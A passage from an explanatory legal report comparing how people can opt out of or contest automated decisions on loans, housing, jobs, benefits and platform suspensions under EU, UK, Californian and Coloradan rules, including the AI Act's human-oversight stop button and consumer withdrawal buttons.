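The Council's May draft requires a demonstrable "abusive intention" instead. Its examples include a person who provokes a refusal in order to demand compensation and a person who offers to drop a request in return for some benefit. An applicant who wants to know why she was refused a loan resembles neither. Some governments wanted companies to need only "reasonable grounds to believe" that a request was excessive. The Presidency objected that this would affect people's rights and depart from recent case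 law, but it left the alternative in brackets for discussion. Cornelißen reports that the October mandate is meant to make refusals easier, and that the Council's press release does not reveal how much easier.

### Old cases under new rules

In its 2026 study, the European Trade Union Institute, the research centre of Europe's trade union confederation, tried to predict the effects by reassessing real workplace cases under the proposed rules. Turki reported one of its conclusions, that Uber would find it easier to argue that automation was necessary for its contracts with drivers.

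Testing the text against real cases is better than arguing about it in the abstract, because the cases show which sentence a company would have used. The conclusion about Uber also follows from the wording, because the drivers lose their most obvious reply if it no longer matters that an employee could have examined a suspected fraud.

But an actual trial might have ended differently from this rerun. Uber's main defence in Amsterdam was that employees had taken the decisions, so the judges' findings concern what those employees did. Under the new rules Uber might have presented different evidence, and the drivers would have answered it. Even if Uber had won on necessity, it would still have owed each driver human intervention and a chance to contest the closure. The institute is also not neutral in these disputes. Workplace cases are a poor guide to loans or insurance, where the person affected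 usually has no continuing relationship with the company.

The Platform Work Directive requires a human to decide whether to suspend platform workers or close their accounts, and the Omnibus would not amend it. In countries that have put the directive into national law, platforms could not automate a driver's dismissal even if Article 22 were loosened. A looser Article 22 could matter more for warehouse staff, office workers and job applicants, whom the directive does not protect unless they work through a platform.

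### One applicant under five sets of rules

Suppose a lender's software refuses a woman a €6,000 loan. The lender handles 300 applications a month, uses no sensitive data and cites the contract she asked for as its basis for automating the decision.

| Rules | May software alone refuse her? | What the lender owes her afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| UK until February 2026 | Doubtful, since staff could have decided | Human intervention, a chance to give her view and a way to contest the refusal |
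| UK now | Yes | The same, plus information about the decision |
| EU now | Doubtful, for the same reason | The same three rights, plus an explanation on request and rights under the new consumer credit directive |
| EU, Commission's proposal | Yes | As in the EU now, if the lender does not treat her request for an explanation as abusive |
| EU, Council's drafts | Probably, because of recital 38 | As in the EU now |

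Her position on the day after the refusal is much the same in every row of the table. She has to ask for a review, and the lender has to provide one.

Under the strict reading of the present EU article, the lender breaks the law by letting software decide, whether or not the applicant challenges the refusal. In Britain today, and in the EU if the Commission's proposal is adopted, the same refusal is lawful in itself. The lender breaks the law only if it handles her challenge badly or breaches some other rule, such as the duty to keep accurate data.

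The EU applicant has an advantage outside Article 22, because the Omnibus does not change her rights under the consumer credit directive. If she had applied for a phone contract or a rented flat, she would not have those rights, and the wording of the contract exception would matter much more.

### Whether any version contains an opt-out

None of these versions of Article 22 lets the applicant tell the lender in advance that she wants a human to decide. She can still refuse consent where a lender asks for it, but the Omnibus would give lenders even more reason to rely on the contract exception instead. The only real opt-out in this history is the written notice that Britain allowed before the GDPR, which the 2025 Act did not bring back.

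The Commission proposed something close to an opt-out elsewhere in the Omnibus. A new Article 88c would have confirmed that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems, and in exchange would have given people an unconditional right to object. Credit agencies commonly rely on legitimate interests. If an agency's scoring counted as an AI system, a person could apparently have removed her data from it without giving a reason, though this would not have guaranteed her a human decision on a loan.

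The Presidency dropped Article 88c in April, partly because it thought an unconditional right to object might be hard to put into practice. The October mandate replaces it with a new article on AI. According to Cornelißen, the new article confirms that the ordinary right to object in Article 21 applies to all processing by AI, whatever the legal ground.

If that becomes law, the loan applicant will be able to object to the bank's use of an AI model on her application. She lacks this right today because Article 21 does not apply when a bank relies on a contract. The bank would no doubt claim compelling grounds to continue because it cannot lend without assessing her, but she could reply that an employee can make the assessment. Article 21 might therefore restore the human alternative that the Commission wanted to remove from Article 22. Nobody has tested this argument, and it would not help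 someone refused under a simple rule, such as a minimum income of €1,500, because such a rule is hardly AI.

The same mandate shows that lawmakers can write exact rules about ease of use. Cornelißen reports that under its cookie rules, a visitor must be able to refuse with one click, and the website may not ask again for the same purpose for at least four months. The Commission had also wanted to make websites obey a refusal that people set once in their browser, but the Council deleted that requirement in June, citing the missing impact assessment. The drafts contain no comparable rule on clicks, forms or waiting times for someone contesting a refused loan, beyond the general duties in Article 12.

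## California's opt-out from automated decisions

From 1 January 2027, many businesses in California that leave important decisions to software will have to let people opt out beforehand, without asking them for a reason. California also has detailed rules on clicks, forms and identity checks. However, a business can offer an appeal to a human instead, which will be cheaper for many.

The opt-out is part of the regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), the state's general privacy law. The state's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, adopted the regulations in 2025. The California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025) is dated 22 September. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have another year to comply with the part on automated decisions.

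### Which decisions and software count

The opt-out applies to "significant decisions", which provide or deny someone financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), decisions about work include hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal. Advertising does not count as a significant decision, and a booking system does not make one when it turns someone away only because the flat is occupied.

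The rules can cover simple software, because they apply to any technology that processes personal information and replaces human decision-making. The California Privacy Protection Agency told commenters that this holds whether or not a company calls the technology AI. The employment law firm Littler warns that even a filter that rejects job applicants who lack a certain certificate may be covered.

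The rules do not apply if a person is involved enough in the decision. That person must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the result. Authority, information and competence also mattered in the Amsterdam case about Uber's drivers, but California's definition does not mention time or a hearing.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) was broader than the final rules and also covered software that substantially helps a person to decide. Dropping those tools brought the rules closer to the GDPR's focus on fully automated decisions, according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*. It also gave employers an obvious way to avoid the rules by adding adequate human review, which Littler advises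 them to consider.

Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, points out that many other automated systems may fall outside the rules because of limits in the underlying statute. The CCPA applies only to certain for-profit businesses, so it does not cover government agencies or many charities. It also exempts personal information that banks process under federal financial privacy law. A woman whose bank refuses her a loan would therefore often have no opt-out in California, even though the regulations list lending as a significant decision.

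### The notice and the request

Suppose a property company's own software accepts or refuses rental applications. Before or when the company collects an applicant's details, it must show her a prominent notice explaining what the software will decide. A vague phrase such as "to make a significant decision" is not enough. The notice must also explain which kinds of information affect the output, how the company uses that output, and how it would decide about her if she opted out. It can leave out trade secrets.

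If the company deals with tenants online, the notice must contain a link to an opt-out form, with a title such as "Opt-out of Automated Decisionmaking Technology". The company must also offer at least one other method, such as a telephone number or a paper form. A cookie banner does not count as one of these methods, because cookies concern the collection of data and not necessarily its use in a decision. The company must not require the tenant to create an account, and she can authorise someone else to opt out for her.

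If she opts out before the software has started on her application, the company may not run it. If she opts out later, the company must stop as soon as feasible, within 15 business days at most, and tell its contractors to stop too. The company must give her a way to confirm that it has processed her request. It may not retaliate, and must normally wait 12 months before asking her to accept the software again.

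The opt-out has two weaknesses for a tenant. If she opts out after being refused, the company must stop processing her data with that software, but the opt-out rule does not require it to make a new decision. The rule also sets no deadline for the human alternative, although the notice must describe it. A company could lawfully use software to answer applicants within a minute but take a week to answer those who opt out.

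### The appeal that can replace the opt-out

A business does not have to offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. The reviewer must understand the software's output and consider anything the affected person submits. The business must explain how to appeal and keep the steps to a minimum.

This exception replaces a choice with a challenge, and the challenge asks more of the tenant.

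| | Opt-out | Human appeal |
|---|---|---|
| When it helps | Before the software decides | After the software has refused her |
| Identity check | Not allowed | Required |
| Time limit | No processing if she asks first; otherwise it stops within 15 business days | An answer within 45 days, or 90 if the company explains the delay |
| Result | The software does not decide about her | A person changes or confirms the refusal |

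A landlord would probably prefer to offer an appeal, because it is likely to leave staff with the least work. Suppose a property company receives 1,000 applications a month and its software refuses 400 of them. To avoid the rules, the company would need an employee to consider all 1,000 properly, since accepting a tenant is also a significant decision. If it offers an opt-out and 3% of applicants use it, staff must decide 30 applications from scratch. If it offers an appeal and 5% of the refused applicants use it, staff must review 20 cases, and the software has already done the preliminary work on each.

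The other two exceptions concern work and education. A business does not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal when it uses software to decide whom to hire or admit, provided that it uses the software solely to assess how well people will perform. The software must also work for that purpose and not unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers software used only to assign work or set pay. Neither exception covers promotion, demotion or dismissal, so a business that uses software to dismiss employees must offer them either an opt-out beforehand or an appeal afterwards.

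### How much choice a job applicant and a tenant have

A supermarket chain uses software to reject job applicants based on their experience and a skills test. If the hiring exception applies, an applicant has no right to have a human read her application, before or after the rejection. The chain must name the exception in its notice. The applicant can have wrong data corrected and ask how the software used her data to reach its result, but the chain has to verify her identity first. If she has no account with it, the chain may have to match three pieces of information and have her sign a declaration under penalty of perjury.

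The regulations define "performance at work" as doing the duties of the job, and they exclude a person's interest in finding other employment. If the chain's software also predicts which applicants will soon leave for a better job, the chain is arguably no longer assessing performance alone, as the exception requires, and would have to offer an opt-out or an appeal. Applicants would struggle to find out that the software makes this prediction, though, and the exception does not require the chain to publish evidence that its software works.

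The tenant is better off, because there is no special exception for housing. The property company must give her either an opt-out or an appeal, but it chooses which. If it offers an opt-out, she can click the link to have a leasing agent decide. If it offers an appeal instead, the software may refuse her because she has changed jobs twice in a year. She can then send her payslips and a letter from her current landlord, which the reviewer must consider. The exception does not require the company to hold the flat during the appeal, so if the answer comes after six weeks, which is within the deadline, another tenant has probably moved in.

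### How California turns friction into legal tests

Article 12 of the GDPR requires organisations to "facilitate" people's rights. California's regulations are more detailed, and they apply to both the opt-out from automated decisions and older rights, such as the right to stop a company from selling one's data.

The main test is "symmetry in choice": the path to the more privacy-protective option must not be longer, harder or more time-consuming than the path to the less protective one. For data sales, opting out must not take more steps than opting in, counting from the first click on the opt-out link to the end of the request. A banner with "Accept All" and "More Information" fails because refusing takes an extra step. A choice also fails if the "yes" button is larger or more colourful than the "no" button, or if the options are "Yes" and "Ask me later".

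Other rules limit how much work a business can create for people who want to opt out. It must not make them scroll through a privacy policy to find the opt-out. It may be breaking the rules if it imposes duplicate forms or unnecessary waits, or if it knows about a broken link or an unmonitored inbox and doesn't fix it. Staff who answer the telephone must know how to process a request, and businesses must test their opt-out methods to make sure they work.

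A design that substantially impairs people's choice is a "dark pattern" even if nobody intended that effect, and agreement that a business obtains through one does not count as consent. This makes the rule easier to enforce, because a regulator can count clicks without having to prove the designer's intent, which is rarely possible.

The limits on identity checks depend on how much harm an impersonator could do. A tenant may be seriously harmed if a stranger gets hold of her file, but if a stranger opts her out of automated decisions, the worst result is the nuisance of a human decision she did not ask for. A business may therefore ask for her name to process an opt-out, but not for a photograph of her holding her driving licence. It may check her identity before correcting her data, but it cannot use the disputed data to do so. For example, a tenant who disputes the address a company holds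 for her does not have to give that address to prove who she is.

The symmetry test is limited for automated decisions because it compares two choices, and a tenant who does nothing has made neither. The software will still decide about her. Unless the default changes, refusing will take at least one more click than accepting, however well the company designs its form.

### Honda's eight fields and two clicks

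The agency applied these tests to American Honda Motor Co. in March 2025. The case concerned opt-outs from the sale and sharing of data and limits on the use of sensitive data, because the rules on automated decisions did not exist yet. But Honda's web form already listed an opt-out from "Automated Decision Making and Profiling" among its five types of request.

According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Order of Decision* (2025), Honda's form had at least eight mandatory fields, including the person's full address, email and telephone number. Honda generally needed only two pieces of information to find someone in its database. It used the same form for every request, so people who only wanted to opt out had to give as much information as people who wanted a copy of their file.

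Between 1 July and 23 September 2023, Honda demanded too much information from at least 119 people and unlawfully turned down at least 20 requests. It also made at least 14 people confirm personally that they had authorised someone else to act for them. Visitors to Honda's websites could allow all cookies with one click but needed two to refuse advertising cookies.

Honda agreed to pay $632,500. According to Kelley Drye's *CPPA Drives Home Enforcement Priorities in CCPA Settlement with Honda*, $382,500 of this was for those 153 people, at $2,500 each, the maximum for an unintentional violation. Honda neither admitted nor denied most of the findings. It also had to separate opt-outs from requests that need an identity check, add a "Reject All" button, and have a user experience specialist test its forms.

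The agency later brought similar cases. In May 2025, for example, it fined the clothing company Todd Snyder $345,178 because the company had an opt-out tool that failed for 40 days and had required people to verify their identity before opting out.

The Honda fine is small for a car manufacturer, and most of the affected people had only filled in a few unnecessary boxes. But the agency calculated it per person, which could make similar violations expensive for landlords and employers. At $2,500 a person, a form that wrongly demands a driving licence from 2,000 tenants could lead to a fine of up to $5 million.

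### Colorado's rights after a refusal

Colorado has chosen correction and appeal over an opt-out. Its legislature passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The governor signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises a new law that requires businesses to tell people when they interact with software that materially influences an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to describe the software's role in plain language. The person affected can then ask for their data, have factual errors corrected and request "meaningful human review and reconsideration", but cannot opt out of the software's use in the decision.

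Colorado's law covers more decisions than California's because it applies even when software only guides or assists a person, provided that the software's influence is material. If a leasing agent in California considers a tenant's score, reads her application and then refuses her, the state's rules on automated decisions do not apply. In Colorado, the same tenant could ask for a review if the score materially influenced the agent. Colorado's law also covers insurance, public benefits and some data that California exempts, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026).

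Businesses owe people a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. A landlord with thousands of applicants might argue that reviewing every refusal costs too much. A rejected applicant cannot sue under the new law to test that argument, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Penalties run to $20,000 per violation, but until 2030 a business normally gets 60 days to fix the violation first, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

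The usability of these rights will depend on the attorney general's rules. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would bar a business from giving its "internal standards or policies" as the reason for a refusal. In one example, a landlord asks a tenant for a deposit of two months' rent because software gave her a risk score of 82 out of 100 for property damage. The landlord would have to disclose the score and the rental and credit history behind it. His letter would also need a clearly labelled link to instructions for requesting a correction or review, and she could submit her request at any time of day.

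In October the graduate student Kerry Thornhill urged California to require reasons specific to each decision, according to Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. Thornhill's argument is much the same as the one the CJEU accepted in the Austrian phone case.

The department revised its draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. The final rules are still to come. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months to comply. The attorney general had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Consumer groups, including EPIC, wanted stronger rules.

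Colorado's law is due to apply from 1 January 2027, the same day as California's. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it, and Davis Polk later noted that the date depends on the attorney general finishing the rules in time. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the start date.

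### Whether an opt-out is worth having

An opt-out is most useful to someone who can tell in advance that software will misjudge her. For example, a rental applicant who has just returned from ten years abroad knows she has no recent American rental history. Opting out lets her explain this to a leasing agent at the start, whereas with only an appeal she must first be refused and then persuade a reviewer to reverse the decision. An opt-out also obliges the company to keep staff who can decide without the software.

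One objection is that few people will use the opt-out. Nobody knows yet, because the duty to offer it has not begun. In the Honda case, the agency counted at least 119 affected people in 12 weeks, at a company that had sold hundreds of thousands of vehicles and other products in California since 2020. This is weak evidence of low use, because the figure may not include every request, people could also opt out of advertising cookies without the form, and the form itself may have put some of them off. People may also care more about losing a flat than about advertising.

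Even if few people used the opt-out, it would still be useful to those who need it, and low use would keep businesses' costs down. But an opt-out that few people use cannot replace a rule like the EU's default prohibition, which also protects people who never read the notice.

The objection about speed is more serious. In a city where good flats go within a day, a tenant who avoids the software by waiting a week for a leasing agent loses her chance. California forbids retaliation against people who opt out, but a company that is merely slow could probably argue that it treats everyone who opts out alike.

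The human may also be no fairer than the automated system. Thouvenin and colleagues raised the same doubt about decisions in Europe. This is a strong reason not to assume that people who opt out will do better, but a weaker reason to deny them the choice, since the tenant with ten years abroad may have good reason to prefer the human agent.

An appeal has an advantage over opting out because a person can wait for the software's decision and object only if it is bad. Suppose the software and the leasing agents would each accept 60 of every 100 applicants. Opting out then gives the average applicant no better odds. If all 40 refused applicants appeal and the reviewer reverses a quarter of the refusals, 70 are accepted in total, but if only four appeal, the total is 61. On these made-up numbers, appealing is better for applicants who persist, as long as a flat is still available when they win.

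The better remedy, an appeal or an opt-out, therefore depends largely on whether a late success is still useful. A successful appeal after 45 days still helps a borrower who is refinancing a debt, but it rarely gets a tenant the flat she wanted. Legislators could require a quick appeal for everyone and an opt-out wherever delay would make the appeal useless, but California lets the landlord decide which of the two to offer.

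## The AI Act's stop button and consumer law's withdrawal button

California's opt-out works before the software has decided anything. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires a stop button that halts a system already running, but the organisation's own staff operate it. Since June 2026, EU consumer law has required online traders to give customers a clearly labelled button for withdrawing from a contract.

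### Who holds the stop button

The AI Act's strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists most of the high-risk systems that make decisions about individuals, including software for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The company that develops such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The Act calls the organisation that uses the system the "deployer", which in the loan example is the bank.

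The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the current text, lists what the overseers must be able to do. They need to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and remain aware that people tend to trust machines too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse any particular output, and to interrupt the whole system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it "in a safe state".

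Article 14 gives these powers to the people "to whom human oversight is assigned". *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal analysis of the oversight duty, explains that under Article 26 the deployer chooses these people, who must be competent, trained and senior enough to act. An applicant refused a loan cannot press the stop button, and Article 14 gives them no right to make an overseer press it.

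Stopping the software would leave the refusal of her loan in place, so she would gain more from the overseer's power to reverse a single output. A bank employee could use that power to grant her the loan while the software continued processing everyone else's applications.

According to *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), Article 22 of the GDPR is about whether a human took part in the decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act is about whether a human can effectively oversee the system. An overseer does not have to handle every case, and the paper argues that well-designed oversight may protect people better than involving a human in each decision. For example, a clerk who approves refusals one by one may not notice that the software has begun to refuse everyone who recently moved house, but an overseer who watches the totals might notice within a day.

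AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, is more cautious in its non-binding guide to Article 14, which usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system because harm to fundamental rights may be hard to reverse. This seems right for benefits, since a family that misses a month's rent can lose its home before anyone spots a pattern in the totals. But validation only helps if the clerk really examines each file.

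### What the person affected gets

The AI Act gives the refused applicant a right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, she can ask the deployer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers all Annex III systems except those for critical infrastructure. It does not let her pause the decision, opt out of the system or demand a review.

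Article 86 applies even if a human made the decision based on the software's output. This could help someone like the third Uber driver, who lost the GDPR's right to an explanation because an employee had interviewed the driver. But Article 86 does not apply where EU law already provides a right to an explanation. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the federation of European consumer organisations, concludes that people who can get an explanation under the GDPR must use the GDPR.

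AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, argues that this overlap may limit the practical effect of Article 86. It certainly does for fully automated refusals. But when an employee takes the final decision, as happens in many organisations, Article 86 could give people a right to an explanation that they lack today.

If the explanation suggests that the deployer broke the Act, BEUC wants people to be able to use it in a complaint to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. The authority can have a system taken off the market, so a complaint is the closest thing the applicant has to a stop button. BEUC also wants deployers to explain decisions without being asked. If they refuse a request for an explanation, BEUC wants them to give reasons within a short, fixed time, whereas Article 86 sets no deadline.

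### The postponed dates

The AI Act's high-risk rules, which include the stop button for overseers, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. This regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is separate from the Digital Omnibus that may change Article 22.

Article 14 will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before the date that applies to them are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a company starts selling a hiring system in November 2027, it can keep selling the same system in 2028 without a stop button. Public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, even for systems whose design has not changed.

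It is less clear when people can use Article 86. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the Act's general start date remains 2 August 2026 except where the amendments set another. They set no other date for Article 86, so the right formally exists already. But the exemption for older systems covers nearly the whole Act. Any system in use today was on the market before December 2027, so a bank could argue that the Act, including Article 86, does not yet bind it as the user of a high-risk system. The bank would probably win on the literal wording. For now, the GDPR is a safer basis for requesting an explanation.

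### How an emergency stop works on a machine

The AI Act does not define a "safe state". *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, adds that the Act does not specify when overseers should intervene or who is responsible if nobody does. Engineers have worked on similar problems for much longer. The international standard ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), sets out how an emergency stop on a machine should work.

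A person must be able to trigger the stop with a single action, at any time and in every operating mode. The stop overrides the machine's other functions, except protective ones such as releasing a trapped person. The machine then stays stopped until someone deliberately resets the device, and the reset itself must not restart the machine. Stopping must not create new hazards. The standard also requires a design that lets people press the button without first thinking about the consequences.

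Some of these rules suit a decision system well. If the software sends out refusals on Sunday night, an overseer must be able to stop it then, without waiting for a manager's approval on Monday. The rule that a reset must not restart the system may be even more useful. Suppose 2,000 applications pile up during a halt. If clearing the halt also restarts the software, it could refuse them all under the same faulty rule before anyone has checked the repair. Perez examined 40 AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding rules on stopping in only seven, none of which fully set out when a system may resume.

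Letting someone stop a system with a single action needs more care here. A factory stop usually affects one machine, whose limits the designers have fixed in advance, while a stop on a benefits system may affect every claimant in a city. The standard allows a protective cover against accidental use, and a confirmation screen could do the same for a benefits system, but requiring three signatures would defeat the purpose of a single-action stop.

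A "safe state" is the hardest requirement to transfer. Stopping the blade is enough to make a saw safe, but people go unpaid while a benefits system is stopped. Perez explains that an abrupt halt at a chemical plant can also do harm, by causing a runaway reaction or releasing toxic gas, so trained operators shut it down in a set order. An overseer of a benefits system can press the stop button without hesitation only if the designers have already decided who will be paid, and how much, while the system is off.

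Stopping the software leaves its earlier refusals in force, unlike stopping a saw, which ends the danger. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which turns the AI Act's requirements into questions for employers, therefore includes one about how they will handle cases the system processed before a halt. If a hiring system has wrongly rejected 500 people, someone has to find them and reopen their applications.

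Even a well-designed stop button only works if someone presses it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing caught in the steps. Perez recounts that passengers walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside him. He died ten days later. Office staff have further reasons to hesitate, because stopping a payment system draws attention and they may have to justify it.

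Perez also had two language models classify reports of harm from AI. They classified about 80% of the 1,213 incidents left after screening as cases where nobody had stopped the system. For economic and societal harms, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional, such as the authority to intervene, rather than a technical means of doing so. The 80% figure probably overstates how rarely people stop AI systems, since a system stopped in time may never cause a reportable incident. But the finding about authority fits automated decision systems, which are technically easy to switch off.

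### Stopping a benefits system

Suppose a city pays 5,000 households €600 in housing support on the first of each month. Software recalculates what each household is due and sends the payment orders to the bank. In April it cuts the payment to €200 for 300 households. Of these, 40 now earn more, but the other 260 cuts are wrong because the software counted one-off tax refunds as monthly income. An official discovers the mistake on 10 April.

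| What the city does | Payments on 1 May | The April cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Halts everything | Nobody receives anything | All 300 stand |
| Halts new calculations and repeats the latest payments | 4,700 households get €600 and 300 get €200 | All 300 stand |
| Pauses one household's cut while it challenges the decision | That household gets €600 and the other 299 get €200 | 299 stand |
| Reverts to the March amounts and pays arrears | All 5,000 households get €600 | The city pays back €400 to each of the 300 |

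Halting everything would do by far the most harm. It would withhold €2.88 million in May, mostly from people whose payments were correct, whereas the mistake took €104,000 from 260 households in April. Repeating the latest payments is a much better safe state, though the 260 households would remain short of money until somebody corrects their cases.

Reverting to the March amounts helps all of them at once, including those who never complained. It also gives €16,000 a month to the 40 households that are no longer entitled to the full amount. The city could accept that for a month or two while staff check the 300 files. Reverting would be riskier if the software had also increased some payments in April, because families entitled to an increase would lose it.

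AESIA's guide uses a similar example, in which software proposes amounts of family aid and an official validates each one. The guide requires a way to deactivate the system immediately and mentions a business continuity plan for restoring the process. A benefits office's plan should list which payments continue during the halt, and staff should rehearse it before payments are due.

### Pausing one decision during a challenge

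The person affected usually wants to pause the decision about her rather than stop the whole system. If the city suspends the cut to her benefits when she challenges it, she can pay her rent while a reviewer studies her file. Articles 14 and 86 of the AI Act do not provide for such a pause, and AESIA's guide does not discuss it. Article 22 of the GDPR does not suspend a contested decision either.

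She can demand restriction under Article 18 of the GDPR while the city checks an income figure she disputes, just as people can during an objection. But restriction covers only the data, so the cut the city has already made may well stand. National law can offer more protection. In Germany, for example, an objection automatically suspends many official decisions, though there are exceptions.

A pause helps only the households that ask for it, and the software keeps making the same mistake in the next tax refunds. A sensible office would therefore treat several similar challenges as a reason to stop calculating refunds and check every household's calculation.

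The main argument against automatic pauses is that they encourage hopeless challenges. If a challenge keeps €400 a month coming, even the 40 households whose cuts are correct have good reason to file one. Pausing the cuts for all 40 would cost the city €16,000 if the reviews take one month and €96,000 if they take six. A household that loses after six months may also have to repay €2,400 that it has already spent on rent, so the city should explain this risk and let households decline the pause.

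Pausing a decision helps people who already have something to lose, such as a benefit, a bank account or access to a driver's app. It does little for a new applicant. If the city refuses her first benefit claim, or a bank refuses her first loan, suspending the refusal doesn't get her any money. She would need a provisional payment or a quick decision.

### A button for consumers

EU consumer law has long let people withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. Traders often made this hard by hiding the procedure behind obscure forms, according to K&L Gates' *New EU Withdrawal Button Requirement* (2026). Since 19 June 2026, a new Article 11a of the Consumer Rights Directive has required traders to provide an online withdrawal function. The function is meant to make people aware of the right and simplify its use, according to a Mondaq article's summary of the directive's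 preamble.

Van Bael & Bellis' *The online withdrawal button* (2026) sets out the main requirements. The button must be labelled "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear. Traders must display it prominently, make it easy to reach and keep it available throughout the withdrawal period. Clicking it opens a short statement in which the customer provides or confirms her name and the details that identify the contract.

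She then presses a second button, labelled "confirm withdrawal", which prevents accidental withdrawals, according to Lexgo's *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops* (2026). So the "one-click exit" requires at least two clicks and a few details. The extra effort seems reasonable, and it serves the same purpose as the cover on a machine's emergency stop. Customers can still withdraw in the older ways, such as by email.

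The idea came from Germany, which already had a cancellation button, the *Kündigungsbutton*, as Hogan Lovells' *EU consumer protection law update* explains. Section 312k of the German Civil Code has required it since July 2022 for many continuing contracts that consumers can conclude online, such as gym memberships. A first button, "Verträge hier kündigen" (cancel contracts here), leads to a page where customers identify themselves and the contract, then press a second button, "jetzt kündigen" (cancel now). Unlike withdrawal, which undoes a new contract, cancellation ends a running contract for the future.

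German law also has an effective penalty. If a trader does not provide the required buttons and page, the customer can cancel at any time without notice. A company that hides the cancellation button to keep customers for another year may therefore lose its right to a notice period. A bank that makes its refusals hard to contest is not penalised in this way, although it may face a fine or a claim for damages.

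The EU withdrawal button is less than six months old, and it is too early to tell how well traders comply. Member states should have passed the necessary national laws by 19 December 2025, but Belgium had still not done so in May 2026, according to Lexgo. In July, K&L Gates described the button as in force in every member state. That shows only that traders must provide one. To find out whether they do, a regulator would still have to check their websites for missing or hidden buttons.

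### What Article 22 leaves unspecified

| | Online withdrawal function | Challenge under Article 22(3) |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Withdraw from contract here" or equally clear words | Not specified |
| Location | Prominent and easy to reach on the website or app | Not specified |
| Availability | The whole withdrawal period | Not specified |
| Steps | A short statement, then "confirm withdrawal" | Not specified |
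| Reasons | None needed | Usually needed to succeed |
| Result | The contract ends | A person reconsiders the decision and may confirm it |

The last two rows explain part of the difference. Pressing a button can settle the return of a coat because the shop does not have to judge whether the customer has good reasons, whereas a bank that reconsiders a loan has to look at evidence.

But the first four rows concern only how someone starts, and lawmakers could specify them for a challenge just as easily. The page where an applicant reads that she has been refused could have a button labelled "contest this decision here". The button would open a form already filled in with her name and application number, with space for her reasons and payslips, and she would receive a dated confirmation. The EU's data protection regulators have recommended a link like this, but Article 22 does not require one.

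A bank already owes a review to everyone who asks for one after an automated refusal. Banks might object that an easy button would bring them thousands of pointless challenges, and some people would surely press it without much of a case. But if a bank can handle the reviews only because people cannot find the form, the hard-to-find form has the effect of a legal exception that Article 22 does not contain.

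According to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Consumer Law*, Germany's new withdrawal function covers online contracts that carry a withdrawal right under the German Civil Code, which include most consumer loans. A woman whose bank approves her loan online can therefore withdraw from it with a labelled button, but if the bank's software refuses her the loan, she may have to search the privacy notice for an email address to contest the decision.

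## Facebook and Instagram's appeal forms and feed settings

The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives people whose accounts Facebook or Instagram suspends more precise rights than Article 22 gives people who are refused a loan. The DSA is the EU's law on online services such as social networks and marketplaces, and has applied to the largest platforms since 2023. It sets out how platforms must handle complaints and lets people switch off feeds based on their profiles. Meta, which owns both platforms, has had to change its appeal forms and feed settings as a result.

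### The appeal inside the platform

Article 20 of the DSA requires online platforms, except those run by small companies, to have an internal complaint system. Users can complain when a platform decides that their post is illegal or breaks its rules and then removes or hides it, stops them earning money from it, or suspends their account. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up.

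The complaint system must be electronic, free and open for at least six months after the platform tells the user about its decision. It must be easy to reach and help people submit precise complaints with supporting evidence. If a complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Either way, it must send a reasoned answer and explain what else the user can do. Qualified staff must supervise these answers, and the platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone.

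Suppose a potter sells her work through Instagram, and the platform suspends her account because its software mistakes her bowls for copies of a famous brand. To use Article 22(3) of the GDPR, she would have to show that software alone made the decision and that the decision affected her significantly. She could probably show the effect, since she lives on those sales, but she cannot know whether an employee looked at her account. Article 20 of the DSA sets neither condition, so she could use it even if an employee had suspended her account or if Instagram had only removed a holiday photograph.

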